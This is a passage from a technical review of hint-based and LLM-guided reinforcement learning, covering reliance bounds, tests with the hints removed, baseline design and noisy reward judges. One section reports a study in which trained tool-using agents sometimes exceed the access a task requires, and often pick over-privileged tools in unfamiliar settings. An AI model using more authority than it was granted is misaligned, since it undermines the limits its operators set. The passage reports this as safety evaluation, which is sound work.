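The log ratio of an answer is the natural logarithm of the learner's probability of giving that answer with the hint divided by its probability of giving it without the hint. This ratio is 0 if the hint makes no difference and about 2.3 if the hint makes the answer ten times as likely. Let ρ_c be the average log ratio over the correct answers that the learner gives with the hint, and let p_h and p be the learner's success probabilities with and without the hint.

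The probability of a particular correct answer is the probability of succeeding at all, times the probability of that answer among the correct ones:

π(τ|q+h) = p_h × P_h(τ | correct)

π(τ|q) = p × P(τ | correct)

Dividing one by the other and taking logarithms gives

ρ(τ) = log(p_h/p) + log[P_h(τ | correct) / P(τ | correct)]

Averaged over correct hinted answers, the last term becomes a Kullback–Leibler divergence:

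ρ_c = log(p_h/p) + KL(P_h(· | correct) ‖ P(· | correct))

A divergence is never negative, so ρ_c is at least log(p_h/p). Rearranging gives the bound:

p ≥ p_h exp(−ρ_c)

Suppose the learner succeeds 80% of the time with the hint and its reliance is 1. Without the hint, it must succeed at least 0.8 × 0.368 ≈ 29% of the time. Its actual success rate without the hint depends on the divergence. The rate is 29% if the divergence is 0, 49% if it is 0.5, and still 80% if it is 1, when the divergence accounts for all of the reliance. In that last case, the hint changes how the learner solves the problem but not its success rate. Low reliance therefore guarantees that the learner does nearly as well without the hint, but a learner with high reliance may also do well without it.

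The bound applies to a fixed policy, so it does not imply that training on hinted answers will raise p. Experiments are needed to test whether low reliance on hints leads to better learning.

Because an answer's reliance is a sum over its tokens, the bound can become very small for long answers. If an answer has 1,000 tokens and an average reliance of 0.01 per token, the total is 10 and the bound shrinks to p_h × 0.00005. Xia and colleagues therefore divide the reliance by the answer's length before using it to score hints. This makes long and short answers comparable, but the bound no longer applies to the divided value.

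A hint's score is the chance of a mixed group (one with both successes and failures) multiplied by exp(−reliance per token/0.3), with negative reliance counted as zero. The hint-writer therefore scores highest when its hints lead to some successes by routes the learner might have found alone. On a geometry question, it learned to write an 18-word hint that suggested introducing a parameter and then eliminating it. A version without the reliance penalty wrote a 108-word hint that set up the equations. The longer hint led to correct answers 38% of the time, compared with 13% for the shorter one.

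The learners nevertheless did better with the penalty. These are average scores on six sets of mathematics questions, without hints:

| Training | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without hints | 21.9% | 41.1% |
| HiLL without the reliance penalty | 23.7% | 42.7% |
| HiLL with the reliance penalty | 24.6% | 44.2% |

Reliance on hints climbed throughout training without the penalty but stayed low with it. The gain from the penalty is only 0.9 to 1.5 points, but it appeared on both learners and on two tests outside mathematics. The comparison between the two versions of HiLL is more informative than the comparison with plain GRPO, because the GRPO figures come from an earlier paper and HiLL took 2.6 to 3.8 times as long per training step.

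Xia and colleagues also noticed that introducing the hint with a phrase such as "Here is a hint to help you" made the learner rely on it more, because the learner then wrote answers that began by referring to the hint. Such answers are very unlikely when there is no hint.

### What a success with help should earn

In *SocraticPO*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026) have a 4-billion-parameter learner answer a science question alone. If the answer is wrong, a teacher model comments on the mistake and the learner tries again. Under an ordinary reward, a correct answer gets the same reward whether or not the learner needed the teacher.

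Their remedy is to reward later successes less. A correct second answer receives the average reward of the first attempts in the batch, and a correct third answer receives the average over all earlier attempts. If 60 of 100 first answers are correct, a correct second answer receives 0.6. If 30 of the 40 second attempts then succeed, a correct third answer receives (60 + 30 × 0.6)/140, or about 0.56.

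They tried this rule and two alternatives with a teacher of the learner's own size and with a much larger one. The table gives the learner's average accuracy on four sets of questions:

| Reward for a correct answer after help | 4-billion-parameter teacher | 27-billion-parameter teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 71.9% | 70.6% |
| Multiplied by 0.8 per round of help | 74.1% | 72.6% |
| Average reward of earlier attempts | 75.0% | 76.2% |

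The same learner reached 73.9% with ordinary reinforcement learning and no teacher. When assisted answers earned full reward, both teachers made the learner worse, the stronger one more so. With the steeper discount, the stronger teacher helped more. This is probably because better help turns more failures into successes, so the reward given for those successes has a larger effect.

In the training curves, full reward made the learner's accuracy with help rise faster early on, but its accuracy without help later fell behind. An engineer who tracked only accuracy with help could therefore be misled. Showing the teacher the correct answer also hurt the learner in most cases, probably because the answer leaked into the advice.

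### When hints should begin and end

In *Scaf-GRPO*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that hints can come too early. Their learner works alone for the first 15% of training. After that, if all its answers to a question fail, it receives increasingly detailed hints: the relevant concept, then a plan, then a concrete step of the solution. The hints stop as soon as one answer succeeds.

A 7-billion-parameter learner averaged 45.2% on seven mathematics tests when trained without hints, 46.2% with hints from the first step and 50.9% with the 15% delay. Any delay between 10% and 40% gave at least 49.5%. Zhang and colleagues argue that many early failures are superficial, such as a badly formatted answer, and that a learner that gets help immediately never learns to fix them itself.

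The evidence for the delay is weaker than the averages suggest. Two of the seven tests have just 30 questions each, and the learner answered each question once. A difference of eight questions on those two tests accounts for about four-fifths of the average gap between immediate and delayed hints. On the other five tests, the delay raised scores by between 0 and 2.2 points. A 1.5-billion-parameter learner also did better with the delay, by 2.8 points on average.

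Other studies start with hints and take them away. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RISE-RL*, train language models on open-ended tasks such as writing and health advice, where a grading model checks each response against a list of criteria. Early in training, the learner also writes responses with a reminder of the important criteria it keeps missing. The team varied when the reminders stopped for a 14-billion-parameter learner in health, and tested it without them:

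| Reminders stop at step | Average of three tests |
|---|---|
| 0 (never given) | 70.9 |
| 20 | 72.0 |
| 40 | 72.4 |
| 60 | 73.1 |
| 100 | 72.0 |
| Never | 71.1 |

Permanent reminders added almost nothing on average, and with them the learner scored two points lower on HealthBench than one that never had reminders. The exact stopping point mattered less. Each row appears to come from a single training run, so the differences between stopping at step 20 and at step 100 may be noise.

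Hou and colleagues also reran an older method, RuscaRL, which mixes answers written with and without criteria in the prompt in the same GRPO group. Its reward collapsed when most of the criteria were removed after about 100 steps, and it had not regained its earlier level by step 500. Part of that drop doesn't reflect lost ability, because the learner had help when it earned the earlier reward. The final tests are better evidence. With 4 billion parameters, the RuscaRL learner averaged 48.2 without hints, while one trained on the same kind of reward without hints averaged 56.2.

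In *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter*, Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026) withdraw hints separately for each question. A stronger language model divides the reference solution into steps and rates their importance. Harder questions start with more of these steps as hints. Each time the learner has seen a question a set number of times, the training software removes the least important remaining hint. When tested without hints, a 1.5-billion-parameter learner averaged 62.6% after this training, compared with 60.8% when the hints stayed throughout and 55.5% before training.

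The choice of hint mattered more than the withdrawal. Giving the learner the first half of every solution produced only 56.5%, barely above the starting point, while giving it the first quarter produced 60.4%.

### Taking away a safety reminder

A prompt can carry rules for safe conduct as well as hints for solving the task, and a learner may come to depend on those too. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to use computer tools without exceeding the access that each task requires. The training prompt described the environment at length and reminded the model to use as little authority as possible. They then tested it on 206 tasks with parts of the prompt missing, in 1,648 episodes per condition:

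| Prompt | Safe success, untrained model | Safe success, trained model | Trained model completes the task but exceeds its authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 61.7% | 97.6% | 0.73% |
| Without the safety wording | 60.9% | 97.6% | 0.97% |
| One line | 58.0% | 97.4% | 1.46% |

The trained model's overall score hardly changes when the prompt is removed, so most of its behaviour no longer depends on the prompt. But the number of episodes with excess authority doubles, from about 12 to 24. These counts are too small for firm conclusions, but they show why a removal test should report rare safety failures separately from success.

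The result was less reassuring in a less familiar environment, ToolPrivBench, which is an outside test of whether agents choose tools with needlessly high privileges. The trained model did so in 45.0% of cases and the untrained one in 45.2%. With a reminder about privileges in the prompt, the rates fell to 37.9% and 41.2% respectively. The training had apparently taught the model something that it used in the new setting only when prompted. An engineer who had removed the prompt only in the familiar environment would therefore have wrongly concluded that the model no longer needed it. Another 400 training steps, half of them on tasks in the style of ToolPrivBench, lowered the trained model's rate to 38.1% without the reminder and 26.7% with it.

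### Where the findings disagree

Hou and colleagues found that permanent guidance was nearly useless, yet HiLL and Scaf-GRPO never switch their hints off and still beat training without them. The difference may be that both give hints only on questions where every unaided answer fails. As the learner improves, fewer questions meet that condition, so both methods withdraw hints one question at a time. *RISE-RL* has permanent reminders too, and gives them on any question with a criterion that the learner sometimes misses.

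HiLL and Scaf-GRPO also give full reward for assisted answers, which was harmful in *SocraticPO*. In *SocraticPO*, help arrives after a failed attempt within the same episode, and answers with and without help compete in the same batch. In HiLL, all the answers in a group have the same hint, so having it gives the learner no advantage. This explanation fits Scaf-GRPO less well, because Scaf-GRPO puts one hinted success among unhinted failures.

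The studies also disagree on how detailed hints should be. HiLL penalises hints that solve the problem for the learner, while removing the concrete hints from Scaf-GRPO hurt performance more than removing either of the vaguer kinds. These results are compatible if detailed hints help as a last resort but do harm when used routinely.

The most practical disagreement is whether to train the learner on hinted successes as if it had produced them without the hint. Zhang and colleagues tried this inside the GRPO update and averaged 47.3%, against 50.9% when the update kept the hint in the prompt. The update compares an answer's new probability with its old one and cuts off large changes. An answer that needed the hint is much less probable without it, and the update treats that drop as a very large change. *RISE-RL* avoids this comparison with a separate, imitation-like loss that raises the probability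 of good hinted answers under the original prompt. It outperformed training without hints on all eight tests at both model sizes.

### What applies to a small control policy

The direction of these results probably carries over to small policies, but the numbers do not. A language model can solve some of its questions before training starts, and it uses the same knowledge of language to process the hint and the question. Practice with a hint to factor an equation may well help it try factoring later without the hint. A small network with a hint field and a flag has no such knowledge. It can learn one behaviour for flag 1 and another for flag 0, with little transfer between them. Tholl and colleagues' network defenders, which received recommendations as inputs, fell below the unguided baseline once their forced guidance ended.

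Small policies do have the advantage that a record of a guided step remains true if the engineer erases the hint and sets the flag to 0, because the environment responds to the action, not the hint. An off-policy learner can therefore train on its hinted successes as examples of acting without hints. For an on-policy learner, a separate imitation loss like the one in *RISE-RL* is safer.

The reliance bound also applies to a sequence of actions. The environment's randomness cancels, which leaves

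ρ = Σ_t log[π(a_t | o_t, hint) / π(a_t | o_t, no hint)]

Strictly speaking, the comparison is between showing the learner each hint and generating the same hint but hiding it. Suppose that at three decisions in the box task, the learner chooses correctly with probability 0.9 with a hint and 0.3 without one, and that hints make no difference elsewhere. Its reliance is 3 log 3 ≈ 3.3. If it succeeds 70% of the time with hints, the bound guarantees a success rate of only 0.7/27, or about 2.6%, without them.

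### Running the test

The most direct check is to freeze the policy and run it from the same starting states, with the same random numbers, under three conditions:

1. **Hints present.** The guide works as it did in training.
2. **Hints absent.** The flag stays at 0 for the whole episode, and every other input from the guide is also gone, including any text that only the guide could read.
3. **Hints wrong.** The flag behaves as in training, but each hint comes from a different episode. The hints then look normal but rarely suit the situation. A harsher version suggests the worst available action.

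The engineer should record how often the wrong hints happen to be good advice, since "move forward" is correct in many states. The engineer should also check the neutral value. If it is 0 and action 0 means turning left, only the flag distinguishes an empty field from advice to turn left.

The pattern across the three conditions is more informative than any one score. With made-up success rates:

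| Present | Absent | Wrong | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 79% | 78% | The policy ignores the hints |
| 80% | 78% | 30% | It can act alone but obeys any hint it receives |
| 80% | 25% | 10% | It needs the content of the hints |
| 80% | 25% | 77% | It reacts to the flag and ignores the content |

The second policy is acceptable if the hint channel is removed in deployment, but dangerous if a software fault could set the flag to 1. The fourth has learned the task but does it only when the flag is 1. Further training with the flag at 0 may fix this quickly.

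Judging whether the hints were worthwhile requires a fourth run, using a learner trained without hints but with otherwise identical inputs and for the same number of steps. If the guided learner scores lower than this unguided learner when tested without hints, the guidance did more harm than good, however high the guided learner's score with hints.

Given Tu and Tu's result on ToolPrivBench, the engineer should repeat the comparison in layouts the learner has not seen. The engineer should also count unsafe actions separately from failures to finish. The test needs more episodes to detect rarer failures.

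If the policy depends on its hints, the log-ratios for individual steps show where. In the box task, they might be near zero everywhere except at the locked door. Training can then start more episodes at the door without hints. A growing share of the other episodes can also run entirely without hints, until no episode has them.

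## Judging whether guidance made training faster or steadier

A policy can work well after its guide is removed and still have learned more slowly than it would have without guidance. Only a comparison with an unguided learner can show whether it did. Researchers often describe the results as "faster and more stable" learning, which can mean that the learner starts better, reaches a given score in fewer steps, ends with a better policy, or varies less. Guidance can improve one of these and worsen another.

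### Four claims, measured on one example

*Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020), a survey of ways to order training tasks, gives standard measures for most of these claims. Jumpstart is the difference in score at the start of training. Time to threshold is the number of steps a learner needs to reach a chosen score. Asymptotic performance is the score at which learning levels off.

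*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) separates variation within a training run from variation between runs. It measures both by the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the values. It also covers the worst cases, such as a large fall from an earlier peak or the average score of the worst runs.

Suppose an engineer trains five guided and five unguided learners on the box task and tests them every 100,000 steps with the guide switched off. The guided learners start from a network pre-trained on the guide's records. In each group, the run with the middle final score has these success rates:

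| Training steps | 0 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 300,000 | 400,000 | 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided | 20% | 40% | 70% | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Unguided | 0% | 10% | 30% | 60% | 80% | 90% |

The five final success rates are 78%, 79%, 80%, 81% and 82% with guidance, and 10%, 88%, 90%, 92% and 94% without it. That gives:

| Claim | Measure | Guided | Unguided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better start | Success at step 0 | 20% | 0% |
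| Fewer steps | First test at 70% or more | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| Better final policy | Median final success | 80% | 90% |
| Steadier within a run | Interquartile range of changes between tests | 20 points | 10 points |
| | Largest fall from an earlier peak | 10 points | 0 points |
| Steadier between runs | Interquartile range of final success | 2 points | 4 points |
| | Worst run | 78% | 10% |

The within-run measure uses changes between tests so that steady improvement doesn't count as instability. The guided run changes by +20, +30, −10, +20 and 0 points, and the middle half of these changes spans 0 to 20. The unguided run changes by +10, +20, +30, +20 and +10 points, and the middle half spans 10 to 20.

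Here guidance halves the time to reach 70% and prevents the occasional failed run, but it makes the typical run less steady and its final policy worse. An engineer who can train five learners and deploy the best one should train without guidance, but guidance might be a reasonable choice if only one run is possible.

Small choices in the analysis can reverse the conclusion. If the threshold is set at 85%, the guided learner never reaches it. The mean final score is higher with guidance, at 80% against 75%, because one unguided run failed, but the median is 10 points higher without guidance. The average score over the whole of training is also higher with guidance, at 58% against 45%, although the guided curve ends lower. Chan and colleagues also advise against using the standard deviation, because scores in training often form two clusters, one near the starting level and one near success.

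Low variation in scores is of little use if the scores are poor. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) trained network defenders whose only feedback was a penalty when the attacker controlled every machine. Training was steady, but these defenders performed worst in the study's main comparison.

### What a fair comparison needs

Every learner should get the same number of environment steps. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) explains that an equal number of episodes is not enough, because episodes can differ in length. One agent might spend 9,999 steps exploring in its first episode, while another finds the goal in 100. By the second episode the first agent may look like a much faster learner, but it has had far more experience.

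Steps that the guide used before the agent's training count as well. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* distinguishes comparisons that leave out earlier training from comparisons that include it. Counting all of those steps makes sense for a guide built for one task, while a team that reuses a guide in many training runs can divide the steps among them. The comparison should also include language-model queries and the hours spent on prompts. In the invented example, guidance saves 200,000 steps, but it saves no time if the queries take longer than simulating those steps. The engineer should also put as much effort into tuning the unguided learner's settings as into the guide's prompt.

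On sparse-reward tasks, plain DQN or PPO is easy to beat because it may never find the reward. A stronger baseline adds an exploration method that needs no language model. Hao and colleagues found that, on three Atari games, LLM-Explorer outperformed both random network distillation and NoisyNet, which adds random noise to the network's weights. Ma and colleagues chose random network distillation as the main baseline for GuidedSAC on continuous tasks because it had been the strongest exploration baseline on their discrete tasks.

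Beating a strong baseline still doesn't show that the language model's knowledge made the difference. Three controls can help:

- A random guide intervenes at the same moments as the real one but picks its actions by chance. If the gain remains, it came from the interruptions.
- A short script by an engineer tests whether the task needed a language model.
- The guide acting alone tests whether the task needed reinforcement learning.

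The last control matters more as language models improve. In *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro write whole policies as code and revise them after seeing the results. The programs matched or beat the best of several standard algorithms in 15 of 19 environments, and needed substantially fewer environment steps in 14. They fell short on four of six MuJoCo tasks, where the policy sets the torque at each joint of a simulated body. If such a program already solves the task, a guided learner needs some other advantage, such as better handling of raw images.

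A language model's training data may also include the test environment. In the same study, the model reproduced the documented layout of a public maze without internet access, so the researchers drew a new maze. They also built random grids with unexplained tile types, some of which could send the agent back to the start. The programs still matched reinforcement learning on these grids, although neither approach solved two of the five. Prior knowledge of the layout therefore can't explain all of the model's success, but a test on a standard grid or Atari game can't separate knowledge of the game from general skill.

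The last requirement is enough runs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites a finding by Agarwal and colleagues that a useless change looked beneficial in about half of comparisons using simple averages over five runs per Atari game, as one would expect if nobody computes an interval. They recommend averaging only the middle half of the runs and reporting a bootstrap interval, which shows how much the result moves when one resamples the runs.

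Researchers disagree about how many runs this takes. *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, finds that bootstrap intervals are unreliable with few runs and recommends at least 100 runs for each algorithm and task. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, chose ten after finding that their intervals narrowed quickly up to five runs and slowly after that. The recommendation of 100 is for ranking many algorithms, some with similar scores, and detecting a large effect takes fewer runs. If guidance made no difference, every guided run would still beat every unguided run by chance in 1 of 20 comparisons with three runs per group, and in 1 of 252 with five. Three runs per group are therefore barely enough on a single task, even when every guided run beats every unguided one.

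### Learning from deliberately damaged advice

Kadkol and Wong measured how much bad advice slows learning. They split the box task into eight skills: finding the key, picking it up, going to the door, opening it, carrying the key to a free spot, dropping it, finding the box and picking it up. Claude wrote a program that did all of this optimally. The researchers then replaced one or two of five skills with random actions, which gave five programs with one damaged skill and ten with two.

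Each damaged program helped a DQN learner in two ways. It provided the starting value estimates through the warm-start that rates states without preferring any action. The researchers kept failed episodes in the data for this step because they show which states don't lead to success. The program also guided exploration as before, and its share of the steps fell to the minimum of 2.5% after the first fifth of training. Here they used the damaged program itself, not the network that imitated it, so that imitation errors wouldn't distort the measured effect of each missing skill.

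The effect depended heavily on which skill was missing:

| Skill replaced by random actions | Program's return alone | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up the key, or opening the door | About 0.88 | About 0.9 within 500,000 steps |
| Going to the door | About 0.56 | Similar, after a short delay |
| Finding the box | About 0.2 | Comparable only near the end of training |

Random actions next to the key or the door soon succeed by luck, so the damage in the top row is mild. The other two rows are a harder test, and there the learner ended up better than its guide. With two damaged skills, most learners reached high returns within 1 to 1.5 million steps. When the damaged skills were going to the door and finding the box, the worst pair, returns levelled off around 0.6 and varied widely between runs. Unaided DQN stayed near zero. With five runs per variant, differences this large are very unlikely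 to be due to chance.

However, random actions are less harmful than some other bad advice because a learner that follows them eventually tries everything. When Claude had to write programs that saw only the learner's partial view, some walked in circles or alternated between the same few moves. To imitate this failure, Kadkol and Wong wrote a poor program by hand that looked only at the square ahead and could try the door before fetching the key. The learner guided by it received almost no reward for 500,000 steps and levelled off near 0.1. That learner copied the program's actions instead of using the value warm-start, so the two tests are not directly comparable, but they suggest that systematic errors do more harm than random ones.

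The study also has only one unguided baseline, plain DQN with no exploration bonus. No learner received the exploration advice without a warm-start, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The researchers gave Claude ready-made functions such as "go to this object", which supplied part of the advice. The returns were measured during training, when the program still chose 2.5% of the actions, so a 30-step episode had a 53% chance of including at least one advised action.

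### Language models as tutors in three games

In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Convergence using Pre-trained Large Language Models as Tutors*, Toral and Lazebnik (2025) tested language-model tutors on Blackjack, Connect Four and Snake. The learner followed the tutor's advice at every step at first, then gradually less often, until it did so at one step in ten for the rest of training. In half of the tutored settings, the software also stored each piece of advice and could reuse it three times in the same state. They conclude that tutoring significantly speeds up learning, and that reusing advice speeds it up further but makes it less stable.

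Their published scores give much weaker support for the speed claim. The score is the average height of the learning curve, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so it mixes the start, the speed and the final level. These are the tutored settings that beat the same algorithm without a tutor:

| Algorithm | Settings above the baseline |
|---|---|
| DQN | 9 of 16 |
| PPO | 5 of 12 |
| A2C, another on-policy algorithm | 1 of 12 |

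Six of DQN's nine successes come from Snake, where untutored DQN did unusually badly, scoring 0.37 against 0.56 for PPO and 0.60 for A2C. Reusing advice raised the score in 10 of 20 direct comparisons. DeepSeek-R1 was the best tutor on average, but its scores come only from DQN on Blackjack and Snake, and DQN with its advice beat untutored DQN only on Snake. PPO and A2C may have done poorly with tutoring because on-policy algorithms have trouble learning from actions they didn't choose.

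Each setting had only three runs, so chance could hide a real benefit or produce a false one. The tutor was also still choosing a tenth of the actions at the end, so the scores partly reflect the tutor's choices.

Toral and Lazebnik acknowledge that tutoring took much longer in real time. Their schedule implies about 2,850 consultations in a Blackjack run of 15,000 steps. DeepSeek-R1 took 30 seconds per answer on average, so the consultations would take about 24 hours if no answers were reused. Reuse saved seven and a half of those hours, even if it didn't reduce the number of steps.

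### Asking for help only when unsure

The most direct evidence for steadier learning comes from Merler, Bonetta and Magnini, in *Guiding Reinforcement Learning with Selective Vision-Language Model Supervision*. They trained PPO on Frozen Lake, an eight-by-eight grid where the learner earns a reward of 1 for reaching a gift without falling into a hole. The guide was Gemma 3, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, and it could act only when the learner was unsure. The software measures uncertainty by the normalised entropy of the policy:

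H = −Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s) / log(number of actions)

The normalized entropy H of the agent's action probabilities is 1 if all four moves are equally likely, and about 0.12 if one move has 97% of the probability and the others share the rest equally. When H exceeds a threshold, there is a fixed probability that the guide chooses the action. The software stores the guide's answer and reuses it in the same state.

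All five guided runs ended with a return close to 1. Some of the five unguided runs also learned quickly, but others stayed near zero throughout training. On average, the guided runs learned only slightly faster. Guidance increased the time per run slightly, from about 85 minutes to about 90.

With only five runs per group, the difference could be luck. If three of the unguided runs failed and guidance made no difference, all three failures would still fall in the unguided group one time in 12. It is also unclear why the guidance helped, because Gemma 3 failed the task completely when it acted alone. Merler and colleagues suggest that its advice may be good for single moves but not for whole routes. Alternatively, any advice at uncertain moments, even random advice, might help a stuck agent make progress. A comparison with a random guide would have tested this.

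New queries to the language model stopped after about 18,000 steps, but stored answers could still influence the learner after that. The number of queries therefore doesn't show when guidance ended, and an engineer removing the guidance also has to stop the learner from using stored answers.

*LLM-Driven Intrinsic Motivation for Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly reports faster and more stable learning, but on thinner evidence. It compares a learner that receives a novelty bonus plus a reward from a language model with one that receives the novelty bonus alone. Each learner had three runs, and at least one run of each got stuck in a poor strategy.

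### When the reward comes from a noisy judge

The clearest negative results concern rewards. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, rewarded learners for following written instructions. A vision-language model turned the instruction and the learner's recent behaviour into lists of numbers, and the reward depended on how similar the two lists were. One reward model, Pixl2R, judged the current image. The other was a variant of ELLM that used instructions from an expert instead of a language model's suggestions. The tasks were the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a grid world in which the learner visits objects in order, and Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game. Higher scores are better:

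| Reward added to PPO | Montezuma's Revenge | Grid world | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| ELLM variant | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| ELLM variant and novelty bonus | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |
| Filtered ELLM variant and novelty bonus | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

Neither reward model beat plain PPO on any task, although the ELLM variant roughly matched it on Montezuma's Revenge. In the grid world and Crafter, the learner did much worse with the ELLM variant and the novelty bonus together than with the bonus alone.

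The main cause was false positives, or rewards for behaviour that did not fulfil the instruction. The models gave high scores when steps were done in the wrong order, when tasks were half-finished and even when "do not" was added to the front of the instruction. In Montezuma's Revenge, learners earned rewards for falling off cliffs.

Huang and colleagues then built artificial judges with known errors. One kind missed some of the correct subgoals. The other rewarded every correct subgoal but also gave a one-time reward of 0.1 for reaching each of certain irrelevant places. The false rewards did more damage. A missed reward leaves the learner with the sparse signal it would have had anyway, but a false one rewards it for going to the wrong place. Visiting ten irrelevant places at 0.1 each would earn as much as reaching a goal with a reward of 1.

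The filter gives a reward only when the similarity passes a high threshold, and only once per instruction. It also subtracts the share of recent steps on which the model classified that instruction as fulfilled. If that share is 30%, the reward is 0.7 instead of 1. The filter improved the original reward models in most settings. However, the filtered ELLM variant, combined with the novelty bonus, clearly outperformed learners without a reward model only on Montezuma's Revenge. In the grid world it roughly matched the novelty bonus alone, and in Crafter it stayed below plain PPO.

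Those experiments used older models that compare images or videos with text, but newer judges have a milder form of the problem. In *VLAW* (2026), a study of robot policies, a fine-tuned Qwen3-VL model classified videos of attempts as successful ("yes") or not, and it produced too many false positives. Counting an attempt as successful only when the probability of "yes" was above 0.8 substantially reduced them in a sample of 40 hand-labelled attempts.

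Dense rewards can also make training worse when no language model is involved. Bates and colleagues compared hand-designed dense rewards with sparse ones in two network-defence simulators, with 25 runs per setting. They scored every defender by the number of compromised machines, whatever reward it had trained on. Sparse rewards that matched the goal produced better defenders and steadier training, as long as learners encountered the reward often. Within-run variation was about ten times as large with dense rewards. Part of that gap may come from the reward scales, since a penalty for each compromised machine covers a wider range than a reward of +1 or −1. The box task lacks such frequent rewards, so the result does not rule out shaping there.

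### The evidence by claim

A dash means that the study gives no separate evidence on that claim.

| Study | Better start | Fewer steps | Better final policy | Less variation | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadkol and Wong, damaged advice | No | Yes | Yes | – | Only baseline is plain DQN |
| Toral and Lazebnik | – | Mixed | About equal | No | Three runs |
| Merler and colleagues | – | Slightly | Fewer failed runs | Yes | One grid, five runs |
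| *LLM-Driven Intrinsic Motivation for Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning* | Yes | Yes | – | Doubtful | Three runs |
| Huang and colleagues, unfiltered rewards | – | – | No, often worse | – | Older reward models |
| *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations* | – | Yes, on the easiest task | Only with hints present | – | No test without hints |
| Ma and colleagues, GuidedSAC | – | Yes | Yes, on Humanoid | – | Number of runs not given |
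| Hao and colleagues, LLM-Explorer | – | – | Yes, in 13 of 15 games | – | Three runs per game |
| LORO | – | Yes | – | – | Six small tasks |
| MIRA | – | Yes | Yes, against plain PPO | – | Mostly small grids |
| LaGO | – | – | Yes | – | Guide learned from expert demonstrations |
| LMGT | Early lead | Yes | Little difference on Pendulum | – | Unclear how the longest runs were feasible |
| Network defence with a language model | Yes, while the guide acted | Yes | No | Mixed | One simulated network |

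The best-supported claim is that guidance reduces the number of environment steps an agent needs to learn sparse-reward tasks. This holds across different algorithms and kinds of guidance, and on key-and-door tasks the effect is often too large to be due to chance. But most of the evidence comes from small grids and simple control tasks that may be described in the language models' training text. Many of the baselines lack an exploration bonus, and few of the comparisons count the time spent running the language model.

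Evidence that guidance produces a better final policy is weaker, because many studies stop while the unguided learner is still failing. These studies show that guidance gives a better policy for a fixed amount of training, which is useful, but not that the advantage would last with more training. In network defence, where the unguided learner trained long enough to catch up, the final policies were about equally good.

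A better start is weak evidence of how well the agent will learn later. If the guide is choosing actions, the early score mostly measures the guide. A learner that has copied its guide can also start with a high score and then collapse, as some of Kadkol and Wong's did.

The claim of steadier learning has the least support. It rests mainly on five runs on one small grid, and on distilled network defenders that varied little partly because they had stopped learning. A better test would use 25 runs per setting, as Bates and colleagues did, and count failed runs separately from ordinary variation.

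## What the trained policy keeps from the language model

A language model that speeds up training can also leave its mistakes in the finished policy. Deng and colleagues, whose LMGT method has a language model score each of the learner's actions, argued in the first version of their paper in 2024, however, that hallucinations (plausible but false outputs) pose a risk only during training, because the model isn't used afterward. In the introduction to the 2025 revision, they drop this argument and say instead that running the agent without the language model reduces computation. They add in a new limitations section that the guidance may mislead the learner where the model's knowledge is inaccurate.

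The original argument is still common, so it is worth setting out in full:

1. A language model sometimes hallucinates.
2. The deployed system never calls the language model.
3. A hallucination can affect behaviour only while the language model is running.
4. Therefore hallucinations cannot affect the deployed system.

The first two premises are true of LMGT, but the third is false. The learner stores the shifted rewards and trains on them, and Deng and colleagues describe the stored experience as containing some of the model's prior knowledge. Guidance is useful only if some of its effects remain after the model is removed. False scores influence the policy through the stored rewards, just as correct ones do.

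No new hallucinations can occur after deployment, but the policy can retain errors from training. Random errors tend to cancel out during training, while consistent ones persist. Suppose the language model's scores favour the right key in 90% of queries and the wrong key in the other 10%. If the model chose the key at runtime, it would take the wrong one in a tenth of episodes. A learner that averages the scores over many visits will rate the right key higher and take it every time. But if the scores favour the wrong key in 90% of queries, the learner will always take the wrong one, unless the environment's reward corrects it.

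*Rate or Fate?* (2026), a study of learning from noisy rewards, warns that feedback from language models can contain systematic biases as well as random noise. Screening out low-confidence feedback does not solve this, because a model can assign high confidence to a wrong answer. *MIRA*, which filters its guide's suggestions by confidence, acknowledges that some high-confidence errors get through.

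### What the learner can inherit

The guide influences which states the learner visits. The program that Claude wrote for Kadkol and Wong's simplest task follows fixed priorities in order: open the door if it is directly ahead, pick up a visible key, go to the door once the key is in hand, and otherwise explore. Data from such a program contain many approaches to the door with the key and few without it, so the learner's estimates for the rarely visited states may be poor. Further training without the guide can correct these estimates if the learner's own exploration reaches those states.

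Habits of action can last even longer. The two-legged gait that GuidedSAC's prompt encouraged was still there at the end of training. Unguided training can remove a habit that lowers the return, as long as the learner still tries alternatives, which the over-confident network defenders rarely did. If a habit doesn't lower the return, the reward provides no signal to change it. A bonus for randomness may gradually weaken such a habit by spreading probability over equally good actions, but an engineer who wants to remove it should penalise it explicitly.

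Errors in the reward leave wrong value estimates. Unguided training can correct these estimates if the learner revisits the affected states and receives the true reward there, and if no false rewards remain in the replay buffer.

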